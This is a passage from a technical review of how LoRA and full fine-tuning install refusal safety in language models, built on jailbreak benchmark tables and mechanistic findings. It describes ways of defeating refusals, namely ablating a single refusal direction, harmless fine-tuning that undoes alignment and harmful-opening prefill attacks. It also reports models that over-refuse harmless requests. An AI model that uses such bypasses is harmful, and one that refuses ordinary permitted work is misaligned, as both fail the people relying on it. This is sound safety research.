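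| Model | Refusal training | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | SALAD-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 36.63 | 34.46 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 2.26 | 2.06 | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
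| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 10.82 | 24.62 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 3.17 | 3.22 | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 60.55 | 43.14 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
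| | Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 5.21 | 3.72 | 5.83 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 39.9 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.15 | 0.06 | 1.12 | 6.20 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

Full-parameter training on safety data alone cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 0.05 per cent or less. But a model that refuses everything would do just as well, and Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that these models often refused harmless requests. Refusals probably explain much of the collapse on MMLU, where an answer earns credit only if it starts with the right letter. The fully trained Llama scored 9.3 per cent there, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, yet it kept nearly all of its programming score. Mistral did worse still, getting almost no mathematics answers right and keeping less than half of its original conversation score.

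Full-parameter training on mixed data is a fairer comparison for LoRA, because it left the models usable. LoRA had a lower attack success rate in all nine comparisons and a higher conversation score on every model, but it scored lower on a few ability tests, notably MMLU for Llama. None of these results suggests that refusal training through an adapter generalises badly. LoRA's remaining failures were mostly on WildJailbreak, which is probably the hardest test of generalisation, since SG-Bench's well-known jailbreaks may resemble some of those in SafeEdit.

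DPO on the same prompts gave a different result.

| Model | DPO | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | SALAD-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, safety data | 15.95 | 1.40 | 2.74 | 7.64 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.95 | 10.46 | 11.74 | 7.66 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 82.6 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 29.40 | 15.11 | 15.80 | 7.71 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
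| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, safety data | 6.45 | 0.76 | 3.98 | 7.37 | 11.8 | 45.8 | 67.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 21.15 | 5.79 | 22.86 | 7.45 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 64.5 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 11.15 | 3.41 | 14.78 | 7.58 | 54.4 | 46.2 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.04 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 |
| | Full, mixed data | 37.20 | 5.84 | 8.96 | 6.19 | 53.0 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 40.00 | 18.91 | 24.84 | 6.53 | 55.1 | 11.8 | 38.5 |

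On WildJailbreak, full-parameter DPO on safety data cut Qwen's attack success rate from 40.05 to 15.95 per cent, while LoRA cut it only to 29.40. Llama's rate fell from 18.30 to 6.45 with full-parameter training and to 11.15 with LoRA. Full-parameter training also reduced the models' capabilities, by very different amounts. It left Mistral nearly useless, so that model's attack success rate of 0.05 per cent means little. Llama lost most of its MMLU score but none of its mathematics score, which again suggests refusals or badly formatted answers more than lost knowledge. Qwen lost 4.8 points in mathematics and less than one point on MMLU and HumanEval. Because Qwen stayed competent, its results are the study's best evidence that LoRA can install less safety than full-parameter training.

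The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-14B, for which Mou and colleagues used adapters of rank 16. Full-parameter DPO reduced the rate on WildJailbreak from 29.55 per cent to 12.05, and LoRA reduced it to 17.40. Full-parameter training also lowered the model's scores by 11 points on HumanEval and nearly 7 on MMLU, while LoRA barely lowered either.

Limited adapter capacity does not explain why DPO with LoRA fell short in the 7B model, because refusal training on the same prompts made the LoRA model safer. It brought the model to 7.80 per cent, well below the full-parameter DPO result, and preserved more of its mathematical ability.

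A second experiment, on repeated patching, also varies the loss along with the training method. Mou and colleagues split the 15 attack types into three groups and trained on one group after another, as a developer might when new jailbreaks appear. After the third round, Qwen was at 14.55 per cent on WildJailbreak and Llama at 1.50 with LoRA, against 21.35 and 8.65 with full-parameter training. However, the LoRA models received refusal training and the fully trained models received DPO. Refusal training beat DPO by a wide margin under both methods in the main experiment, so the loss alone could account for LoRA's lead.

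### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines' argument about adapter capacity supports the same conclusion. Its researchers trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and chose the best learning rate for each. Low-rank adapters learned as fast as full-parameter training until they had processed a certain amount of data, then fell behind because they kept learning, but less efficiently. Lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner.

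By a rough calculation, safety training is well below this limit. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, which gives an upper bound on the information needed to memorise a text. If the safe answers in SafeEdit average 200 tokens, memorising all 4,050 of them would take at most about 810,000 bits. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, with its 3 million parameters, could store about 6 million bits, or seven times as much. Learning a general habit of refusal should take less than memorising every answer. This is consistent with the experiments of Mou and colleagues, in which rank had only a slight effect and very high ranks weakened safety.

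Reinforcement learning needs even less room. In supervised training, every token of the target answer is a separate lesson. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer of its own and receives one score for the whole of it. The update is

G = S · Adv,

where S is the direction in the weights that makes this answer more probable, and Adv, the advantage, is how far the score exceeded the average. S depends only on the model and its answer. Whatever the update conveys about the trainer's wishes must therefore come through the advantage, a single number. This is the reason for the estimate of about one bit per answer, and the answer's length makes no difference to it. With answers of several thousand tokens, the model receives roughly a thousand times less information per token than in supervised training.

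Thinking Machines applied this reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from 5.3 million scored answers, and predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. The argument covers methods that use one score per answer, and other kinds of reinforcement learning may get more information from each answer.

The amount of information in DPO training data is harder to estimate. The label marking the better answer in each pair carries at most one bit, but the wording of the answers also carries information when another model wrote them, as GPT-4 did in SafeEdit. In either case, 4,050 pairs should not exceed the capacity of a rank-8 adapter.

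### Rank 1 in reasoning models

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible, on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The three models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Models trained this way often lose some of their earlier safety training. Retraining them to refuse harmful requests tends to make them reason worse, an effect researchers call the safety tax.

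The training examples paired harmful requests with one short thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. LoRA used rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices. The LoRA models were about as safe as the fully trained ones on two sets of harmful requests, and they kept nearly all of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. The fully trained models lost much more. As with the chat models, some of that loss came from refusing harmless tasks, since they often declined to write code.

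To see how many directions full-parameter training had used, Xue and Mirzasoleiman computed the stable rank of each update:

‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁(ΔW)².

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with 50 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 50, while one with singular values of 5.46 and 0.37 has a stable rank of 1.005. In most layers of the 14B model, the full update had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. Most of those directions were probably unnecessary, since LoRA produced the same refusals with one direction per matrix. None of the higher LoRA ranks tested gave a better overall balance of safety and reasoning than rank 1.

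They also varied where they placed the adapters in the 14B model. Adding adapters to the attention matrices did not help. Within each feed-forward block, an up projection expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, a gate projection scales the entries of that list, and a down projection returns it to its original length. Training the up projection alone worked as well as training all three, and better on programming. Training only the gate or only the down projection worked less well. When only 16 of the 48 layers had adapters, layers 17 to 32 worked better than an earlier or a later group, and nearly matched the result from all 48.

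Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test these models against jailbreaks because, they say, stopping jailbreaks typically requires defences beyond safety training. Rank 1, which is one direction per matrix, might be enough for a model to refuse a plainly worded request for help with a crime, but not to recognise the same request inside a role-play. The rank-8 adapters of Mou and colleagues did stop most disguised requests, so a low rank can provide that kind of safety, but whether rank 1 is enough remains open.

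### Why spare rank might do damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simple linear model that first learns a base task, representing reasoning, and then a new task, representing safety. The two tasks depend on separate directions in the input. The new task's data contain a little noise along the base task's directions, and responding to that noise only adds error. Full-parameter training therefore erases the base task's weights if it continues until the loss can't fall any further.

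LoRA cannot erase everything, because it has only r directions to spend. If the new task needs r_ft of them, the best use of the remainder, called the overshoot (Δ = r − r_ft), is to erase the strongest directions of the base task. The loss on the base task is then at most about

C · Δ / (stable rank of the base task's weights),

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the base task completely. Suppose that refusing needs one direction and the adapter has rank 8, so the overshoot is 7. If the base task has a stable rank of 118.5, the bound is 6 per cent of C. If it has a stable rank of 15.5, the bound is 45 per cent. In simulations with these two values, many ranks worked well for the first and only a narrow range for the second. With a stable rank of 1.2, no rank preserved the old task and learned the new one. An adapter whose rank is too low for the new task fails in a different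 way, by not learning it.

The theory covers training that runs to the end, but real safety training stops much earlier. In the linear model, the base task fades at a rate proportional to the variance of the noise. If the noise is small, full-parameter training that stops soon after learning the new task would keep most of the old one. Part of the safety tax could then come from training too long or too fast.

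The theory predicts that LoRA loses its advantage when the ability to be preserved is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and found that LoRA no longer balanced safety and usefulness well. They suggest that following instructions involves fewer directions than reasoning does. But Mou and colleagues' larger chat models kept their conversational ability very well under LoRA refusal training, so LoRA's failure on the small model may be due more to the model's size or the learning rate than to the kind of ability being preserved.

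### How the learning rate can create a gap

The learning rate is a serious problem for this comparison. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate, 0.00005, for both methods, with 5 passes through the data for full-parameter training and 10 for LoRA. That is 50 times the rate that Mou and colleagues chose for full-parameter training, after finding that high rates made models trained this way forget. Plotting the results after every pass shows the effect of shorter training, but not of a lower learning rate. Some of LoRA's advantage on reasoning may therefore come from a rate that was too high for full-parameter training.

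Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning can also hurt LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA needed ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning across 14 Llama and Qwen models. According to its *LoRA Primer*, people who switch to LoRA often keep their old rate by mistake, so their adapters learn too slowly and look weaker than they are.

No one has fully explained the factor of ten. Part of the reason may be that B starts at zero, so the adapter learns slowly until B has grown. This fits the finding that the best multiplier is closer to 15 in runs of fewer than about 100 steps. However, when Thinking Machines tried to derive the ratio by treating full-rank LoRA as equivalent to full-parameter training, they got the hidden state's length divided by 2α, which is 64 for a length of 4096 and an α of 32. The factor of ten is also not universal, since *Learning Rate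 Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* identifies a common setup in which LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same best learning rate.

Mou and colleagues did use a learning-rate ratio of ten, but their LoRA models could still have been undertrained under DPO. If the batch size was 32, one pass through the 4,050 pairs would take about 127 steps, which is near the range where LoRA benefits from a higher ratio. Thinking Machines also found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full-parameter training, whatever the LoRA rank.

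A controlled experiment shows how large a false gap can be. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models of 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe. For the main test they used an encoder, a model that reads and classifies text but does not write any. Each method had 15 runs with different random seeds, on the same 29,095 examples. The learning rates followed the usual rule, with 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full-parameter training. Full-parameter training won by 84.63 to 82.57 per cent. (These scores average the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so that guessing earns 50.)

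Before any run, Alderete and colleagues decided to treat the methods as equivalent if they differed by less than 2 points. Showing equivalence requires the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie between −2 and 2. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because an experiment is small. The interval ran from 1.17 to 2.95, so full-parameter training was ahead, but it was unclear from this test whether its lead was large enough to matter.

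They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate data, and each did best at a quarter of its original rate. The ratio of ten between the rates had been right, but both rates had been too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full-parameter training's by only 0.2. When they repeated the main test at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45 and full-parameter training 84.07. The new interval for full-parameter training's lead ran from −0.75 to 0.00, which counts as equivalence even with a margin of 1 point. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds also fell from 1.99 to 0.65.

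On its own, the first test would suggest that LoRA is about 2 points worse at recognising unsafe prompts, even though Alderete and colleagues followed the standard advice on learning rates. Their unusual scaling factor may have contributed to the gap. They divided α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank, which made the adapter's contribution four times as strong as under the usual formula.

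The finding that LoRA and full-parameter training are equivalent applies to prompts like those in the training set. On WildJailbreak, at the original learning rates, the encoder scored 63.8 per cent with LoRA and 69.6 per cent with full-parameter training, a wider gap than on familiar prompts. The wider gap could reflect poorer generalisation or be another effect of the excessive learning rate.

Results from a companion model that can generate text cast some doubt on whether LoRA generalises worse. When the model learned to give only a verdict, it scored 55.7 on WildJailbreak with LoRA and 57.7 with full-parameter training. When it also learned to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, it scored 69.0 with LoRA and 68.7 with full-parameter training. A sentence of the same length with no relevant content did not help LoRA. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can improve the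 verdict only by changing what the model learns in training. With this more informative target, LoRA did as well as full-parameter training on unfamiliar jailbreaks, without any change to its rank or learning rate. All of these models classify prompts instead of answering them, so the result applies to chat models only by analogy.

### LoRA in reinforcement learning and preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older form of preference training, developers fit a reward model to human judgements, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) used LoRA for the second step on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Automatic judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI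 model 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for a published model trained with full-parameter updates and 37.0 per cent for the model both started from.

Sun and colleagues could not afford a full-parameter run, so they compared their LoRA model with a published full-parameter one. Theirs trained for 100 steps and the published one for the equivalent of 40, so LoRA's small lead does not show that it is better. The settings mattered more than the method, since the LoRA model scored about 6 points lower with α at 1 than with α at 64. A comparison with α at 1 would have made LoRA look clearly worse for RLHF. The test measured how well the models followed instructions, not whether they refused harmful ones.

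RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When Sun and colleagues removed this penalty, the LoRA model did no worse, scoring 48.2. They suspect the adapter itself keeps the model close to its starting point. RLHF tends to make answers less factual, but LoRA largely avoided this.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, tested that suspicion on reasoning tasks, with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the KL divergence, which tells how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original, and found that it grew with the adapter's rank. They also proved an upper bound for a one-layer network. It has the form x·eˣ, with

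x = C(2√r + √d + √k)²,

where C depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the gradients. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, x grows by only 23 per cent between rank 1 and rank 64, so the measurements are better evidence than the bound.

If LoRA keeps a model close to its starting point, the DPO results on safety make more sense. A chat model on which 40 per cent of jailbreaks work has to change a lot to become safe, and a method that limits change will preserve many of its failures along with its abilities. Refusal training has no reference model to stay close to and pushes directly towards each safe answer, which may be why it moved the adapters further than DPO did.

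Preference training does not always widen the gap between the methods. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. After supervised training, the fully fine-tuned model was right 89.87 per cent of the time and the LoRA model 87.70 per cent. After DPO, the scores were 90.05 and 88.48 per cent, so the gap narrowed slightly. Feng and Yang ran each configuration once and chose the DPO settings using the fully fine-tuned model, which may have favoured it. The task also has only two possible answers, which makes DPO very similar to supervised training.

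### Shallower safety or less training

A model with too little safety training should fail more often against all kinds of attack. A model with shallow safety, meaning safety that generalises poorly, should resist attacks like those it trained on but do badly against others. The published figures allow a crude check, if SG-Bench represents the more familiar attacks and WildJailbreak the less familiar ones. If two models do equally well on SG-Bench but one has shallower safety, that one should do worse on WildJailbreak.

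Mou and colleagues' most closely matched comparison is between two Qwen2.5-14B models after DPO. The LoRA model had an attack success rate of 3.15 per cent on SG-Bench, against 2.49 for the model trained on mixed data with full-parameter updates. On WildJailbreak the LoRA model had the lower rate, at 17.40 against 21.45. Among the 7B Qwen models, LoRA's rate was higher on SG-Bench (15.11 against 10.46) and about the same on WildJailbreak (29.40 against 29.95). Neither pair suggests that the adapter's safety is narrower. This evidence is weak, because the general data in the mixture may itself have made the fully trained models more willing to answer disguised requests.

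A proper test would train models with both methods at a range of learning rates and with several seeds, saving each model at many points. It would then pair LoRA models with fully fine-tuned ones that are equally safe against new prompts of the trained attack types. Each pair should also refuse harmless requests equally often, since a model can look safer just by refusing more. SafeEdit suits this test because only 15 of its 48 attack types are in the training set. If the LoRA models did worse than their fully fine-tuned counterparts on the other 33, their safety would be shallower. If the difference disappeared, the original gap would have come from the amount of training.

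Repeating the test at several ranks would help identify the cause of any gap that remained. *GA-LoRA*, a thesis on training models to be helpful, harmless and honest at once, starts from the hypothesis that the limit on rank makes the update deviate from the direction full-parameter training would take. If so, the gap should persist at every learning rate and shrink as the rank rises. A gap that stayed the same at every rank would suggest that the cause is instead the way LoRA trains a product of two matrices.

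## Where the trained behaviour sits: layers, directions and first words

If LoRA produces shallower refusal, the difference should appear inside the model or in how training changes its answers from token to token. Most research on these questions has examined chat models that large developers trained at length, and it found that refusal is narrow in those models too, since it depends largely on one direction in the hidden states and safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Narrow refusal alone therefore doesn't show that a developer used a small adapter.

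### Finding the refusal direction

The several thousand numbers in a hidden state mark a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the direction in this space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They ran each model on 128 requests of each kind, averaged the hidden states h for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

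r = mean(h, harmful requests) − mean(h, harmless requests).

They repeated this at every layer for each formatting token between the request and the answer, when the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate directions. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and tone, so a candidate may have little to do with refusing. They therefore tested every candidate on 32 further requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

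The 13 chat models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the chosen direction from their hidden states largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. All 13 models had such a direction, although the developers of Qwen and Yi had used supervised training for alignment and those of Gemma and Llama had used preference training.

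Arditi and colleagues also showed that a rank-1 change to each matrix that writes to the hidden state has exactly the same effect as removing the refusal direction. Even a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible, is therefore large enough to disable refusal in a model with 70 billion parameters. Installing refusal may take a larger update, because the model also has to learn which requests to refuse.

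A single direction does not fully account for refusal in some models. Without its refusal direction, Llama-2-70B-Chat had an attack success rate of 62.9 per cent on 159 harmful requests, but only 4.4 per cent when it also received its standard written instructions, which include safety guidelines. Llama 2 could evidently still refuse by some other mechanism. For Qwen 72B, the instructions made almost no difference (79.2 per cent without them and 78.0 with them). Later work often allows for several directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, describes refusal with a cone, a region spanned by a handful of directions.

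### How the training objective changes the direction

Adversarial training teaches a model to behave well despite disturbances introduced during training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first was the released model, with Meta's ordinary safety training. The second was trained with disturbances to its embeddings, the numbers that represent the input tokens. The third was trained with disturbances to its hidden states at the fourth layer, a method called latent adversarial training. For each pair of harmful and harmless requests, they subtracted the harmless request's hidden states from the harmful one's, then used SVD to measure how much of the variation in these differences lay along each direction.

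| Training | Strongest direction | Second direction | Refusal rate without the model's own refusal direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) |
| Ordinary, then embedding-level adversarial | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% (33.9–42.3) |
| Ordinary, then latent adversarial | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) |

Latent training concentrated refusal in two directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. They conclude that this left the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction than ordinary training did. But the intervals for those two versions overlap, so the difference of 3.5 points could be due to chance. The version with embedding-level training had a much clearer advantage. It also had the least concentrated representation, but three versions of one model are too few to show that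 concentration was the cause.

Both adversarial versions included an adapter. One was more concentrated than the released model and the other was less concentrated, which suggests that the training objective mattered more than the adapter. The study did not test adversarial training without an adapter, so it cannot rule out a smaller effect from the adapter.

Removing the refusal direction had the greatest effect at layer 14 of 32 in all three versions, so the location of refusal hardly changed. This fits the finding that adapters in the middle layers alone are nearly enough for refusal training.

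### Whether geometry predicts fragility

If a narrow representation makes refusal fragile, a measurement of the representation might predict which models will lose their refusals in later training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, proposed such a measurement, the Geometric Fragility Score. It requires an aligned model and the base model from which its developers made it. At each layer, the method finds the direction v along which the aligned model's hidden states vary most, after a heavy penalty for variation that the base model also shows. It then measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along v. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The score adds up the layers:

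GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) · |d| · (1 − |cos(v, r)|).

Here ℓ is the layer's index, L is the total number of layers, and r is the difference-of-means direction at that layer. Late layers that strongly separate the requests along a direction unlike r add most to the score. Higher scores are meant to indicate more fragile alignment.

The study covered 21 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but no single test included all of them. The table gives the results for the four main models. The researchers measured separation on requests they had not used to find the direction. The last column shows how often the models answered harmful requests after LoRA training on 200 harmless instructions.

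| Model | Separation in d (95% interval) | Fragility score | Harmful answers after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.23 (2.96–3.51) | 1.597 | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.97 (2.68–3.24) | 1.670 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.71 (2.50–2.95) | 1.469 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 (2.56–3.12) | 1.315 | 68% |

The intervals show that the models represent harmful and harmless requests differently. But a model can distinguish such requests without refusing the harmful ones, so Lee, Lee and colleagues also tested whether removing particular directions at one layer reduced refusal. In four of six models, removing at least one of the directions reduced refusal, though which one varied between models. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 68 per cent of harmful requests with the difference-of-means direction removed, and 86 per cent with a random direction removed. For Gemma the figures were 92 and 96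 per cent. These effects are much weaker than those Arditi and colleagues found, probably because Arditi's group removed the direction at every layer.

The evidence that the score predicts fragility depends on one model, Gemma. Of the seven models that received later training, five had rarely answered harmful requests beforehand. Four of these five ended up answering all of them, so comparing those four can't show whether a higher score means greater fragility. Gemma had the lowest score of the five and answered an average of 68 per cent over three runs (range 48 to 80 per cent). Even if the score were meaningless, Gemma would have had the lowest score one time in five. Gemma also reached 100 per cent after training on some smaller sets of instructions.

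Something else about Gemma may explain its resistance, since a Gemma 2 model was also the exception in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A better test would include Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored lower than Gemma but were not trained further.

Scores may also be related to training method. DPO-trained models have the four highest scores, but three of the four are from the Mistral family, and the researchers did not control for the base model or the data. The study used LoRA only at the later stage, so the results do not show whether refusal is more fragile when it is first trained with LoRA.

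### What DPO leaves in place

Lee, Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO models score high because DPO leaves undesirable features in the model and changes only how strongly they are expressed. The idea comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium write less toxic text. In each of this model's 24 layers, the feed-forward block stores 4,096 value vectors and adds them to the hidden state in proportions that depend on the input. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the hidden states, then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the direction it had learned. Several of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

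DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It hardly changed the weights, and every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic vectors became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the hidden state away from the region that activates them. DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. When the researchers made seven of the vectors easier to activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

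Full-parameter training also left the old behaviour intact and easy to recover, because it changed every part of the network only a little. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the reference model kept the changes small. DPO with LoRA uses the same penalty.

A small adapter could reproduce at least part of this mechanism, even though the changes involved a large number of value vectors. In the layers just before a toxic vector, most value vectors moved along roughly the same line, opposite to the overall shift in the hidden state. Most of them had slightly negative activations, which reversed the sign of their contribution. An update that moves many vectors along a single line has rank 1, even if each vector moves by a different amount.

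Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, accept that DPO barely changes the weights but dispute the emphasis on toxic vectors. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons (each neuron being a value vector with its activation) to their post-DPO values. This reproduced 23.9 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and, in three larger models, 16.5 per cent (Mistral-7B), 3.1 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 2.5 per cent (Gemma-2-2B).

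The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the hidden state away from toxicity, and the others pushed it towards toxicity. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful ones into four groups by whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative. Changing all four groups together reproduced about 85 per cent of DPO's effect in Llama and 94 per cent in Gemma, and exceeded it in the other two models. It is unsurprising that this sometimes worked better than DPO itself, because the groups leave out every neuron that worked against the reduction.

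The two studies therefore disagree about which components reduce toxic output, but neither found that DPO erased the ability to write toxic text. It is less certain that the same holds for refusal, because avoiding rude words in a continuation is a simpler task than judging a request, and GPT-2 Medium is not a chat model.

### Why training mainly changes the first words

Refusal can also be narrow in the answer itself. To measure this, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and compared what an aligned model and its base model predicted at each token of the answer. For token k, the measure is the KL divergence

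D(k) = Σ π_aligned(v) · log( π_aligned(v) / π_base(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. Suppose that the base model begins its answer with "Sure" 80 per cent of the time, with "I" 10 per cent and with something else 10 per cent, while the aligned model gives these openings 1, 98 and 1 per cent. The divergence is then 2.17. If the models later split their predictions between two words 60–40 and 55–45, it is only 0.005.

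For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so not all of the change concerns safety.

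Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data and the loss. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would write after one. Refusals are also highly uniform, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

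Preference training has a similar shortcut. The DPO loss depends on the log-probability of each whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of a harmful answer by 8 reduces the loss equally whether the drop comes from the first token or is spread over a hundred tokens. If it all comes from the first token, the rest of the answer is as likely as before once that token is in place.

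Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to gradients instead. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. Late tokens contribute only to their own terms, and their gradients pass through a longer context, which they argue dilutes them. They think this happens in all training that predicts text one token at a time. As it stands, the argument is too general, because the same kind of training teaches models to write long, coherent texts.

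A more specific explanation comes from Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once an answer has begun with "I cannot", even the base model expects the rest of a refusal, so there is little left to learn. In refusal training, the push on the score of a target token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the push that a token with a probability of 0.5 gets. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every late token has a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training the gradient of the model's late predictions is smaller than

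C · √(2ε),

where C is a limit on how strongly the trained numbers can affect the model's output scores. The result covers both refusal training and DPO, and it continues to hold over many steps if the steps are small enough.

Real models meet the condition only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening words but levelled off nearer to 0.5 than to 1. When ε is 0.5, √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer implies any suppression. The theorem identifies a plausible tendency but doesn't show how strong it is in practice.

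*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that in reinforcement learning the gradient vanishes after the point where an answer's harmfulness is settled. If the first 20 tokens settle it, every continuation earns the same score, so the updates towards different continuations cancel out on average. This leaves no training signal for the later tokens, so more careful optimisation would not help.

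### The objective, the data or the adapter

None of these explanations depends on how many weights can change. LoRA trains the entries of A and B, which affects the constant C but not the probabilities the base model gives to late tokens. Full-parameter training and LoRA should therefore both produce shallow refusals from ordinary data. An adapter could still make refusals shallower, because an upper limit on late gradients does not determine the ratio between early and late changes.

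Changing the data alone can deepen alignment considerably. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, half of the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, and the attack success rates fell:

| Attack | Before | After |
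|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

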